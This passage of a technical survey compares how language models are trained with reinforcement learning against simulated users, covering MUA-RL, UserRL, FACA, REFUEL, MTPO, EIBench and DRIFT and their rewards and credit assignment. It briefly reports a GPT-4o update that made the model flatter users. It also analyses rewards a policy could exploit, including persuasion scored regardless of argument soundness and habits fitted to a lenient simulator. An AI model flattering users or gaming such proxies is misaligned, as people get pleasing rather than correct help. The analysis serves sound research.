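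*Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes simulated users with different personalities and communication styles who converse with an agent. The model then learns to imitate the successful conversations. This gives it a wider range of histories, but they are already recorded when it trains on them.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives the clearest account because it describes two approaches side by side. The first applies last-turn training to tools. The developers annotate the correct tool call at each step of a task. The model sees the earlier calls from the annotated record and writes only the next response, which a rule checks against the annotation. In the second approach, the model works through the whole task itself, and for some tasks it has to get the full requirements from a simulated user. It earns a reward only if its format is correct and the task is complete.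 The developers use both approaches, and say they added the second because a predetermined sequence of decisions gives the model no chance to explore or plan for itself.

*GLM-4.5* described putting simulated users inside reinforcement learning in a few lines of a long report. Later that month, MUA-RL claimed to be the first work on tool use to do so. Other reports may leave out a step for reasons of space or competition, so an omission is not evidence that the developer skipped the step.

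### MUA-RL: one reward for the finished task

MUA-RL, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, and UserRL, from Salesforce, are open pipelines in which a simulated user replies to the model throughout training. Their papers give enough detail for a reader to tell what the reward measures.

MUA-RL trains customer-service agents on tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by changing records in a database. It proceeds in two stages:

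1. The model imitates about 2,000 synthetic conversations, so that it can use tools at all. These cover nine scenarios, some with real tool servers and some with a language model inventing the tools' output.
2. The model then serves customers played by GPT-4o, for up to 30 turns per task. It makes eight attempts at each task, and GRPO compares them.

An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task under the company's rules and 0 otherwise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose this over partial rewards for correct formats or tool names because the model can then reach the right result by any route.

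Zhao, Wang and colleagues also dropped one of τ-bench's requirements during training because they found that it made correct tool use harder to learn. In the original version, an agent could complete the task and still fail if it didn't tell the customer some required information, such as how many items were in stock. A simulated customer still takes part in every conversation, but the reward never directly checks whether that customer learned what they needed to know. What the agent tells the customer affects the reward only if it changes the finished task, for example by getting the customer to give an order number or approve a refund.

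The training set consists of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. These counts match the sizes of τ-bench's published test sets, so the model's τ-bench scores may partly reflect tasks it was trained on. Its results on other benchmarks are better evidence of general skill.

### UserRL: a score for every turn

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments and trained in five of them, mostly with the open model Qwen3-32B as the user. How much of a "user" the model meets varies a great deal:

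| Training environment | What the user does | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | States preferences when asked suitable questions | 0.2 for drawing out a preference, 0.2 for a successful search, 0.8 or 1 for a good booking |
| Customer service | Makes requests adapted from τ-bench | Completing the task |
| Persuasion | Argues for a claim and reports any change of opinion | The distance moved toward disagreement |
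| Story puzzle | Answers "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to questions | A better explanation than the best so far |
| Hidden function | Applies a fixed rule to numbers, with no language model involved | The right answer to a test case |

Some of these rewards are risky. In the travel environment, drawing out five preferences gets the same reward as making one ideal booking. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus is never subtracted later, so it can change which policy scores best. In the persuasion environment, the reward doesn't depend on whether the arguments are sound.

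Since the environments score each turn, the developer must decide how those scores become advantages. UserRL first combines the turn rewards in each conversation into one score. It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these scores over eight conversations with the same starting task. Every token in turn $t$ then receives

$$A_t=\frac{\tilde r_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is a reward for that turn, possibly after some adjustment.

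Using the turn's raw reward discourages information gathering equally whether or not it leads to the right answer. Suppose the model makes two attempts at the hidden-function task, testing four sets of numbers each time before answering, and only one answer is correct. The conversations score 1 and 0, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5. In the successful attempt, the final answer gets an advantage of +1, but each test gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The tests in the failed attempt also get −1. Qian and colleagues report that training on raw rewards soon collapsed. They attribute this to such turns getting zero advantage, but their formula gives these turns a negative advantage.

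The alternative that worked best for them gives every turn in a conversation equal credit, as ordinary GRPO does. They describe this as assigning a constant to every turn. The constant has to be that conversation's own score, because a constant shared by the whole group would give successes and failures the same advantage.

Researchers must also choose how to combine the turn rewards into a score for the whole conversation. The simplest option is to add them up. Discounting later rewards did better in the paper's tests, and the published configuration multiplies a reward by 0.8 for each turn after the first. A correct answer is then worth 1 on the first turn, 0.41 on the fifth and 0.035 on the sixteenth, the last turn allowed.

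A discount this steep can discourage clarifying questions. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, answering at once succeeds immediately half the time and on the second turn another 18% of the time, while asking first succeeds on the second turn 81% of the time. Without a discount, the expected reward is 0.81 for asking and 0.68 for answering. With a discount of 0.8 per extra turn, these become 0.648 and 0.644, practically a tie. The developers wanted to encourage efficiency, and long interrogations do annoy people, but a discount of 0.8 implies a specific burden on the user for each extra turn, which nothing in the pipeline measures.

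### Rewards based on the user's reaction

With a single reward at the end, the simulated user's messages affect training only through the outcome. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use those messages as a second source of credit. Their method, FACA, starts from models fine-tuned on MUA-RL's data. With each message, the simulator also writes a hidden label for what it is doing. Confirming, finishing or supplying requested information counts as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing the goal counts as −1, and vague messages count as 0.

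FACA compares each label with those at the same position in other attempts at the task, then adds the result, with a weight of at most 0.5, to the advantage from the final outcome. It assigns this credit only to what the agent did since the user's previous message. In the team's own tests, this raised average success compared with using the final outcome alone.

The labels are rough evidence of quality. Zhao, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a user's change of goal may have nothing to do with the agent. A user will probably also challenge an agent that correctly refuses a refund, and the agent will then get a −1. The comparison is imperfect too, because by the third exchange two attempts may have reached quite different points in the task. The outcome reward limits the effect of these problems, which is presumably why the researchers gave it the larger weight.

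*MIMESIS*, from Meta (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated user's private thoughts as well as its messages to train an agent. The researchers first trained a model to play users, using human conversations, people's explanations of why they wrote their messages, and 13 patterns of realistic behavior, such as gradually shifting the goal. They then froze this simulator and trained an agent against it. After each agent reply, the simulator writes a private thought and a public message, and a coach condenses both into notes on how to serve the user better. A copy of the agent reads the notes and re-scores the tokens of the reply already written, and the agent trains toward those scores.

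The deployed agent sees only the public conversation, which could cause problems when the notes contain something it couldn't have known. For example, if the notes mention that the runner with the sore knee wants to race on Saturday, the copy may favour advice about racing when the agent should have asked.

| Recipe | Earlier turns | Replies optimized | What the reward depends on | Does a user answer during training? |
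|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, single steps | An annotated record | The next response | A match with the annotation | No |
| GLM-4.5, whole tasks with a user | The model's own | All | Correct format and a completed task | Yes, simulated |
| MUA-RL | The model's own | All | A completed task | Yes, GPT-4o |
| UserRL | The model's own | All | Scores for individual turns | Yes, Qwen3-32B or a fixed rule |
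| FACA | The model's own | All | A completed task and labels for the user's reactions | Yes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| MIMESIS | The model's own | All | Task reward, plus coaching based on the simulator's thoughts and messages | Yes, a purpose-built simulator |

"The model's own" applies after the opening. In the whole-task recipes, a stored task still fixes how each conversation starts.

Recipes can also mix the two approaches. nano-verl's *Recipe* for a method called CollabLLM uses a simulated user to sample possible continuations of the conversation, then computes the reward from them, with a language model as one of the judges. The reward can reflect what happens after a reply even if the earlier turns came from a file.

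### User tokens, chat templates and deleted reasoning

MUA-RL and UserRL both build on verl, an open library for reinforcement learning. Libraries like this store a conversation as a list of messages, and a *chat template* turns the list into one string with markers for who wrote each message. To train only on the model's words, the software must locate them in that string.

verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes one way to do this. Each time the model writes a message, the software formats the conversation without it, formats it again with it, and takes the difference as the model's tokens. The software masks everything else, which in MUA-RL means users' messages and tool results.

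Turning tokens into text and back doesn't always give the same tokens, as Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains, and the resulting errors can be hard to notice. A model might write "Saturday" as "Sat" and "urday", and the software might read it back as a single token. Training would then adjust the probability of a token that the model never produced. Saving the original tokens as the model produces them avoids this problem.

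According to verl, the templates for Qwen3 models also cause a problem by deleting private reasoning from earlier messages. Adding a message therefore changes the old part of the string, so the difference between the strings before and after is no longer just the new message. As *multiturn forward pass* explains, the same deletion rules out training on the whole conversation in a single pass.

By default, verl keeps all the model's earlier reasoning in the context, both when the model generates replies and when it trains on them. This keeps generation and training consistent, but long conversations may overflow the context window. If the chat template deletes old reasoning once the model is in use, the context will also differ from what the model saw in training.

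MUA-RL avoids the issue by turning off Qwen3's private reasoning. The agent can still call a "Think" tool, but that text stays in the transcript like any other tool call. In UserRL, the model talks to the user by calling a tool, and the user's answer comes back as the tool's result. Some templates keep reasoning when tool results come in and delete it only when a new user message arrives. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes such a rule. Under that rule, a model trained in UserRL would keep its reasoning for the whole conversation during training, then start losing it when real people type ordinary messages.

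A default setting can also make the reward miss part of the conversation. According to one version of *Multi-Turn Rollout*, the documentation for Swift, another open library, the reward function receives only the model's last reply by default. A developer who wants to score the whole conversation has to fetch the transcript separately.

### What closed developers disclose

After withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI described its reinforcement learning process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company gives the model a prompt, asks it to write responses, and rates them using several reward signals. One of the signals in that update came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

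This description resembles the bandit setup in InstructGPT, but it fits several procedures. The prompt could be a single question or a stored conversation of twenty turns, and some ratings could depend on a simulated continuation. The description was also a short explanation for the public, and models that use tools may have been trained differently.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback, a set of written principles and training in selected character traits among its training methods. It doesn't explain where the earlier turns in the training conversations came from or how many later turns the reward covered, so outsiders can't place these models in either table. Good behavior in long conversations wouldn't be enough to place them, because it could come from imitation, last-turn training on fresh histories, or training with simulated users.

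### Why developers keep using recorded histories

Part of the reason is cost. UserRL's settings imply roughly 200,000 simulated conversations (about 1,600 tasks, eight attempts at each and 15 passes), and MUA-RL's imply about 33,000. UserRL trained models of only 4 and 8 billion parameters, but its total is larger than the number of transcripts in the Anthropic dataset that the DPO paper used. Every conversation also needs a second model to play the user. Qian and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because stronger models would have been too expensive.

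Recorded data also stays useful for longer. One company used the Anthropic dialogues for its reward model in 2022, another group used them for a new algorithm a year later, and both could compare results on the same examples. A conversation generated for GRPO is useful for about one update, because the policy then changes and the software generates new conversations. Researchers would have to collect human conversations that respond to the current policy again each time. Phan and colleagues describe such data as costly, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale.

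Training through whole conversations is also less stable. Both open pipelines begin with imitation because the models did worse without it. UserRL's training collapsed when it used turn rewards in the most obvious way, and MUA-RL's agents learned well only after it dropped a reasonable requirement. A developer whose last-turn training already works has to weigh these problems against a benefit that may be hard to estimate in advance.

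The last reason is that developers lack a simulated user they can trust. Phan and colleagues tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench tasks with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with leading commercial models playing the customer. With two small pretrained models as the customer, its success rate was about 15 or 16 points lower than with real people. An agent trained with the commercial models would therefore get much of its practice on customers who are too easy to serve. In a recorded conversation, a person wrote the user's messages. That person was replying to a different model, but the messages are fixed, so the policy being trained can't make them more cooperative.

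## Training experiments with simulated users

Even an unrealistic simulated user is useful for comparing training methods. A researcher can train several copies of one model in different ways, have each copy talk to the same simulated user, and attribute differences in the results to the training. The researcher can also return to the middle of a conversation and see how the simulated user responds to a different reply. This wouldn't work with a person, who would still remember the first reply.

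The 2024 experiments mainly test whether it helps to use on-policy histories and to train early replies on the conversation's outcome. Most of the 2026 papers assume that both help and look for better ways to assign credit.

### Two continuations from one transcript

REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, trains a model on pairs of conversations that are identical up to one turn and then continue from two different replies. For each pair, the software draws an opening prompt from a dataset, a conversation length of one to five turns, and the turn where the two conversations split. The current model and the simulated user generate both conversations, and a reward model scores each one as a whole.

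The update uses the same relation between Q-values and log-ratios as the derivation of DPO for conversations. The current policy takes the place of the reference model, and $1/\eta$ takes the place of $\beta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The part of the relation that depends only on the transcript is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi'(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi'(\tilde y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(\tilde y_h\mid s_h)}\right]=Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)-Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,\tilde y_h).$$

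Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $y_h$ and $\tilde y_h$ are the two replies. Nobody can observe the Q-values on the right, so REFUEL replaces them with the difference between the two final scores. It then fits $\pi'$ by least squares, which averages out the random variation in individual pairs.

Suppose conversations continuing from "Is the knee swollen?" score 0.3 higher on average than those continuing from "Rest for two days." With $\eta=1$, the update's target is to multiply the odds of the question relative to the advice by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. This requires no second network to estimate values, but each example requires running part of a conversation twice.

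### Testing the two ingredients separately

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model played the user, with instructions to read the dialogue so far and write the user's next question. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of complex reasoning tasks. For the test, each trained model held five-turn conversations from 500 opening prompts, and GPT-4 compared these with the original Llama 3 model's conversations, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

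The experiment included the four combinations of history and target described earlier, as well as Last-Turn-Offline, which trains on pairs of final replies already in the dataset instead of generating new ones. The researchers ran the simpler versions with three algorithms: DPO, RLOO (which compares each reply's score with those of other samples, much as GRPO does) and REBEL, the single-reply method that REFUEL extends.

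| Training | RLOO, average | DPO, average | REBEL, average | REBEL, turn 1 | REBEL, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Turn-Offline: recorded history and replies | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 42.2 |
| Last-Turn-Mixed: recorded history, new final replies | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Last-Turn-Online: on-policy history, final reply only | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Multi-Turn-Mixed: recorded history, any turn | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 54.6 |
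| REFUEL: on-policy history, any turn | – | – | 56.6 | 55.2 | 58.6 |

With all three algorithms, both changes improve on Last-Turn-Mixed: on-policy histories add 2.0 to 3.7 points to the average, and training replies at any turn adds 1.1 to 5.9. With REBEL, each change alone adds 2.7 points, and REFUEL, which makes both, gains 5.1, so the two effects seem roughly additive.

The smaller gaps are uncertain, however. With 500 conversations, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces that error, but by less than averaging five separate samples would, because all five figures come from the same conversations. REFUEL's lead of about 2.4 points over the versions with only one of its ingredients could easily be chance, but its lead over Last-Turn-Mixed is harder to attribute to chance.

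The results don't establish whether using on-policy histories matters more than training turns other than the last. Gao and colleagues write that methods with on-policy histories consistently outperform those with recorded ones, but the RLOO results contradict this. With RLOO, training any turn from recorded histories scored 50.2, while training only the last turn on on-policy histories scored 48.0. With REBEL, the two methods tied.

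REFUEL also trails at the first turn, where it wins 55.2% of comparisons and Last-Turn-Mixed wins 60.0%. By the fifth turn, it leads by ten points. One would expect this if REFUEL had learned to give first replies that are slightly less impressive but lead to better conversations.

Differences in the length of the training conversations may also explain part of Last-Turn-Online's advantage late in the conversation. In the recorded data for Last-Turn-Mixed, 54% of the conversations had one turn and only 3% had five. In the simulated data for Last-Turn-Online, each length made up about 20%, so it trained on fifth replies six times as much as Last-Turn-Mixed. A fairer test would have used the same mix of lengths for both.

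The difference in lengths matters less when comparing Last-Turn-Mixed with REFUEL. Because REFUEL picks a random turn within each conversation, about 46% of its examples concern a first reply and only 4% a fifth reply. Last-Turn-Mixed has similar proportions, so REFUEL's ten-point lead at turn five probably doesn't come from extra practice at that turn.

Nearly all of REFUEL's gain came from its first round of training. The average win rate was 56.3 after that round and 56.6 after the second. The original model wrote all the histories for the first round before training began. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of on-policy histories by generating one large batch at the start, at least when training changes the model as little as it did here.

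The paper claims that the 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperforms the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations. The smaller model led by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 at turn five, but the standard error of each difference is about 3.2 points if the two samples are independent. The larger model was well ahead in the first two turns and on average, where it scored 61.2. It also played the user, so it was talking to a copy of itself when it was tested.

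### When the user's questions are fixed

In Gao and colleagues' other experiment, the user asked a fixed list of questions. On the Anthropic dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the original model, slightly more than the three versions of REBEL, which won between 78.6% and 80.2%. The differences were much larger on UltraInteract, where REFUEL won 79.6%, Last-Turn-Online 73.4%, Last-Turn-Mixed 70.4% and Multi-Turn-Mixed only 34.4%. The RLOO version of Multi-Turn-Mixed did just as badly.

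Training replies at any turn from recorded histories helped with a simulated user, but made the model much worse than the original when the questions were fixed. This may be because a question written in response to one answer can make little sense after another. But REFUEL continued its conversations with the same fixed questions and had the highest score, so this can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments also used different reward models and updated different parts of the network.

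Comparing sample conversations, Gao and colleagues suggest that REFUEL's model learned to build on what it had already worked out and to give shorter answers. The other models tended to start the problem over at every turn. In one sample, about tiling a floor, REFUEL's model wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm. The experiment measured which conversation GPT-4 preferred and didn't separately measure how many problems each model solved.

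### Critics that value whole replies

A learned estimate of a reply's value can replace REFUEL's second continuation. *ArCHer* (2024), by Yifei Zhou and co-authors, is the usual starting point for this approach, which researchers call hierarchical. At the upper level, a network called a *critic* learns from the outcomes of conversations to estimate the value of each whole reply. At the lower level, the language model learns to write the reply token by token, with the critic's estimate as its reward. The critic has to predict over only a handful of turns, although the conversation may contain thousands of tokens.

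Gao and colleagues say that online actor-critic training of this kind improved performance in practice. They chose not to use it because a second large network uses a lot of memory and can make training unstable.

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the method of Lang and colleagues, also estimates one value per turn, but unlike REFUEL, it compares two complete conversations that the model generates from the same starting topic and that share nothing else. A preference model estimates the probability that the first is better than the second. That probability is the outcome of the conversation, and the turn-level values help assign it to individual replies. A reply therefore gets credit if it leads to a better conversation than the model usually has on the topic, including conversations that diverged from the start.

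MTPO also does not give each conversation a single score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which uses such scores, if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must also prefer A to C. Real preferences can be circular, and then no set of scores fits them. MTPO instead aims for a *Nash equilibrium*, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Lang and colleagues prove that an idealized version, with a separate entry for every state and action, converges to such an equilibrium for preferences that include a KL penalty. A variant called MTPO-τ generates its conversations with a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which keeps them more varied.

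### Teaching a simulated student

Lang and colleagues tested these methods in a task they call Education Dialogue. A teacher must explain a topic to a student who prefers a particular way of learning, such as discussion, and the teacher doesn't know this preference in advance. The researchers fine-tuned small models to play the teacher and the student, using sample conversations written by Google's Gemini Ultra. They then trained only the teacher with reinforcement learning, based on Gemini's judgments of which conversations better matched a written description of good teaching.

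The researchers compared this with training on judgments of single replies. In the first version of that baseline, the judge saw two possible replies and had to assess their effect on the overall conversation. With Gemini Ultra judging 1,000 new conversations, the results were as follows:

| Comparison | Models with 770 million parameters | Models with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF preferred to single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
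| MTPO-τ preferred to single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ preferred to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The paper gives both directions of each comparison, and the two figures for the 93–95% entry add up to 102%.)

A second single-turn baseline continued the conversation from each of the two replies before the judge chose between them. The teacher trained this way won 48.5% of comparisons with the teacher trained on direct judgments, according to a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. In theory it should have done better, because the judge used in training could see what each reply led to. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as training changes the policy. A continuation shows how the old teacher would have handled the student's answer, and the new teacher may handle it differently.

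With the smaller judge, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF in 60.1% of direct comparisons, but it beat the original fine-tuned model less often than single-turn RLHF did (78.8% versus 83.6%). Win rates against a common opponent, which REFUEL's experiment used, can therefore rank two methods in the opposite order from a direct comparison. MTPO and MTPO-τ had the best results on both measures.

In a second task, the model played a car dealer and the reward was the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4. When the methods had to learn only from recorded preferences between two conversations, RLHF reached 53.2 and MTPO reached 58.6, with margins of error of 0.3. MTPO thus matched reinforcement learning on the price.

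Gemini wrote the example conversations in Education Dialogue, supplied the preferences and judged the main comparison. Lang and colleagues say that their goal in this task was to match Gemini's preferences, and that human ratings would only be a proxy for that. The results are good evidence that conversation-level training optimizes a conversation-level preference better than single-turn training does, but no evidence that a student would learn more.

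### The user's next message as credit

MTPO's value network has to learn which replies were good from the outcomes of whole conversations. FACA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, takes this information from the simulator's labels for its own messages (+1, 0 or −1). If $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for completing the task, the tokens written just before a labelled message receive

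$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,\frac{f-\mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

where $f$ is the label, and $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the labels at the same point in other attempts at the task. This can help even when the outcome provides no information. With the 8-billion-parameter model, all eight attempts at a task had the same outcome 39% of the time, so GRPO alone would have learned nothing from them.

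To isolate this change, Zhao and colleagues started FACA and ordinary GRPO from the same fine-tuned models and used the same simulated user, tasks and settings for both. They trained three copies with each method at two model sizes, using only airline and retail tasks. They then tested all of them on nine sets of airline, retail, telecom and banking tasks from three versions of τ-bench.

| Tasks completed (%) | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
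|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |
| Average of the two telecom sets | 30.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 83.2 |
| Average of the other seven | 35.9 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |

The overall gains of 5.9 and 10.2 points depend heavily on the two telecom sets. Without them, the gain falls to 2.7 points for the smaller model and about 0.4 for the larger one. Some scores went down. On one of the retail sets, the larger model completed 62.3% of tasks with FACA and 69.0% without it.

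Zhao and colleagues attribute the telecom result to how much a user's message reveals. In these tasks, the customer has to change settings on their own phone and report what happened, so their next message often shows directly whether the agent's last instruction worked. In an airline task, the agent mostly works with a database that the customer can't see, so the customer may thank the agent even when it has just booked the wrong flight.

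The failures suggest that the gain is also rather narrow. The agents sometimes tried to operate the customer's phone themselves, which the software rejects, and too many such errors end the task. In one of the two telecom sets, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with FACA completed 73 tasks that its counterpart did not. In 68 of those, the counterpart had used up its allowance of errors. FACA's agent made such mistakes too, but in the example the researchers trace in full, it handed control back to the customer after two rejections.

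### Scrambling the reactions

A reward that varies from turn to turn might help for reasons unrelated to the user, for instance by adding variety to the updates. Zhao and colleagues checked this with the smaller model by keeping the labels but breaking their connection to the agent's behaviour:

| Training (one run each) | Average of all nine sets | Average of the telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 34.7 | 30.3 |
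| Label credited to the right part of the conversation | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Label shifted by one exchange | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| Label randomized | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Label reversed | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Shifting the labels and randomizing them each removed the whole gain. This is strong evidence that the content and timing of the reactions matter, although each condition was run only once.

The three runs behind each average in the main comparison have very similar scores. For the larger model trained on outcomes only, they scored 42.4, 42.5 and 42.6. Separate training runs tested once each would normally vary more, so a replication by another group would be more informative than further runs of the same kind.

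The agents also did better in two settings they had not trained for. On PARE-Bench, which tests whether a phone assistant can anticipate what its user needs, the smaller model completed 15 of 143 tasks with FACA and 9 without it. The larger model completed 19 with FACA and 15 without it. These counts are small and come from single tests. In Co-Gym, where an agent and a simulated user share a workspace, FACA was ahead on 13 of 16 measures but slightly behind on most of the travel-planning measures.

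FACA's labels contain more information than a real person's reaction would. The simulated customer has a written description of what it wants and is instructed to confirm a right proposal and challenge a wrong one, so the labels can reveal part of the correct solution. A real customer may agree to the wrong fix because it sounds convincing. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with labels based only on visible messages, or with real users.

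### Credit from the user's changing mood

A simulator can also keep a running score of how the user feels. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 role-play scenarios in which a model has to comfort someone, refuse a request without losing the user's goodwill, recover from its own mistake, or get to know a stranger. After every reply, the simulated user updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model.

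The final score measures how far these numbers have moved from their starting values. A score of +100 means that the conversation reached a realistic good outcome for the scenario, 0 means no change, and −100 means a complete breakdown. Training uses this outcome together with a reward for each turn:

$$r_h = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{fall in negative emotion}}{100}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{improvement in the relationship}}{100}.$$

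Adding these rewards to every turn's advantage would count the overall improvement twice, since it already determines the outcome. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the conversation's own average, $\bar r$:

$$A_h = A^{\text{outcome}} + 15\,(r_h-\bar r).$$

Suppose three replies each improve both numbers by 10 points, and a fourth makes both 10 points worse. The turn rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and they average 0.05. If the outcome advantage is +1, the first three replies get an advantage of 1.75 and the last gets −1.25. The average advantage is still 1, but training now discourages the one bad reply in a good conversation.

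Zhu and colleagues say this redistributes credit without changing the outcome signal. That is true of the average within each conversation, but the method can still change which reply training favours. Suppose a model refuses a request, which makes both numbers 10 points worse, and then offers an alternative, which improves both by 30. In another conversation it gives in, which improves both by 10, and neither changes afterwards. The first conversation ends better, so suppose its outcome advantage is +1 and the other's is −1. The refusal gets $1+15(-0.1-0.1)=-2$, while giving in gets $-1+15(0.1-0.05)=-0.25$. Training would discourage the refusal more strongly, although it led to the better ending. Zhu and colleagues report that differences between turns are usually much smaller than this, so such clear reversals should be rare. But the bias is always toward replies with an immediate benefit,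 which is the problem training across turns was meant to solve.

Even so, the turn rewards were very effective on this benchmark. Training with them raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. Without the turn rewards it reached only −4.9, and with turn rewards that kept their average it reached +10.0. The largest differences were in scenarios about comforting someone and recovering from a mistake. In the scenarios about refusing, the trained model scored +0.2, barely improving the user's state, but all 15 existing models the researchers tested scored below zero.

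The researchers then replaced the simulator, Qwen3-Max, with one from a different developer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Model | Score with the training simulator, before → after | Score with the other simulator, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −22.4 → +22.4 | −23.7 → +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.4 → +28.7 | +5.8 → +18.9 |

The smaller model kept about 90% of its gain, but the larger one kept only about half. The larger model beat all 15 existing models with the training simulator, but seven of them beat it with the other simulator, so some of what it had learned evidently suited the training simulator in particular. The models that the simulators were built on also scored unusually high with their own simulators. One ranked third with its own simulator and eleventh with the other, and the other model ranked second and tenth. This is a reason for caution about the training results, since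 the trained models belong to the same Qwen family as the simulator used to train them.

Both models also improved on two outside tests of emotional and social skill, and lost two to four points on a difficult mathematics test. People ranked the 15 existing models in more than 4,000 comparisons, and their ranking largely agreed with the simulators'. Those comparisons didn't include the trained models.

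### Reweighting conversations generated in advance

All the main methods so far have the model hold new conversations during training. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They derive the distribution over complete conversations that would maximize the usual objective, the score minus a KL penalty, if any distribution were possible. It is the reference model's distribution with each conversation weighted by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the conversation's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

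A developer can therefore generate conversations once with the reference model, weight each one, and then train by ordinary imitation. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, scoring 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and $\beta=0.2$. Scaled to average 1, the weights are about 2.5, 1.5, 0.02 and 0.02. The new model learns most from the first attempt, somewhat less from the second and almost nothing from the failures.

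Mu and colleagues report that this matches or beats multi-turn reinforcement learning on mathematical and general reasoning tasks, using close to the same compute as ordinary fine-tuning. The small benefit of REFUEL's second round also suggests that histories from the starting model may provide most of the gain. If so, a developer may not need to keep producing new ones.

DRIFT simulates the user with a single fixed message. Whenever an answer is wrong, the software appends something like "Incorrect, please try again", and the model tries again until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The method trains only on the last reply of each attempt, because the earlier replies in a successful attempt were all wrong and imitating them would reward mistakes. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates their objective. The model therefore practises recovering from its errors, but an early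 reply never gets credit for making a later success possible.

DRIFT's weights would also cause a problem with a user whose replies vary, because a high score that came from a lucky user response would still increase the weight on the assistant's reply. Suppose one assistant reply always leads to a score of 0.6, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on what the user writes. The first is better on average. But with $\beta=0.2$, the average weight is $e^{3}\approx 20$ for the first and $(e^{5}+1)/2\approx 75$ for the second. If the reference model chose each half the time, training would raise the second reply's share to 79%, whereas the best policy under the original objective would choose it only 38% of the time.

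### Effects inside one simulator

Because these experiments change one part of the training at a time, they can support causal claims that logs of real conversations can't. The clearest case is FACA's randomized labels, where the starting model, the tasks and the simulated customer stayed the same, so the lost performance must come from the labels or from chance. REFUEL's paired continuations isolate the effect of a single reply by showing what would have happened after a different one.

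But every such effect depends on how the particular simulator responds. The trained models in these papers were scored in conversations with simulated users, mostly by automatic judges, though CollabLLM also tested its model with people. Even when the algorithm works correctly, training finds replies that suit the simulator's response distribution, and those replies can be wrong for people.

REFUEL's simulated user, for instance, always asks another question. In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, where some users left, asking first was worth 0.76 and answering at once 0.67. If nobody leaves, every wrong guess gets a correction and a second attempt. Asking first is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and answering at once is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.925. A model trained with this kind of user would learn to guess, which is the better choice in training but the worse one when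 some users leave instead of correcting it.

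## Whether simulated users stand in for people

A simulated user supplies the response distribution $T$, so training fits the model to the simulator's mistakes as if people behaved that way. In one trial with people, a model had improved greatly in conversations with its simulator, but people liked it no better than before.

### How a simulator's errors become habits

A policy learns different habits from different errors in the simulated user. The table uses the earlier example of an ambiguous request, where success earns 1 and each extra turn subtracts 0.05. Each row after the first changes one feature of the user.

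| User | Value of answering at once | Value of asking first | Habit that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original example | 0.67 | 0.76 | Ask |
| Too patient: never leaves | 0.93 | 0.85 | Guess and wait for a correction |
| Reveals the aim at once: first answers are right 90% of the time | 0.93 | 0.76 | Answer without checking |
| Too cooperative: answers every question, but still often leaves after a wrong guess | 0.67 | 0.85 | Ask, even if real users dislike questions |
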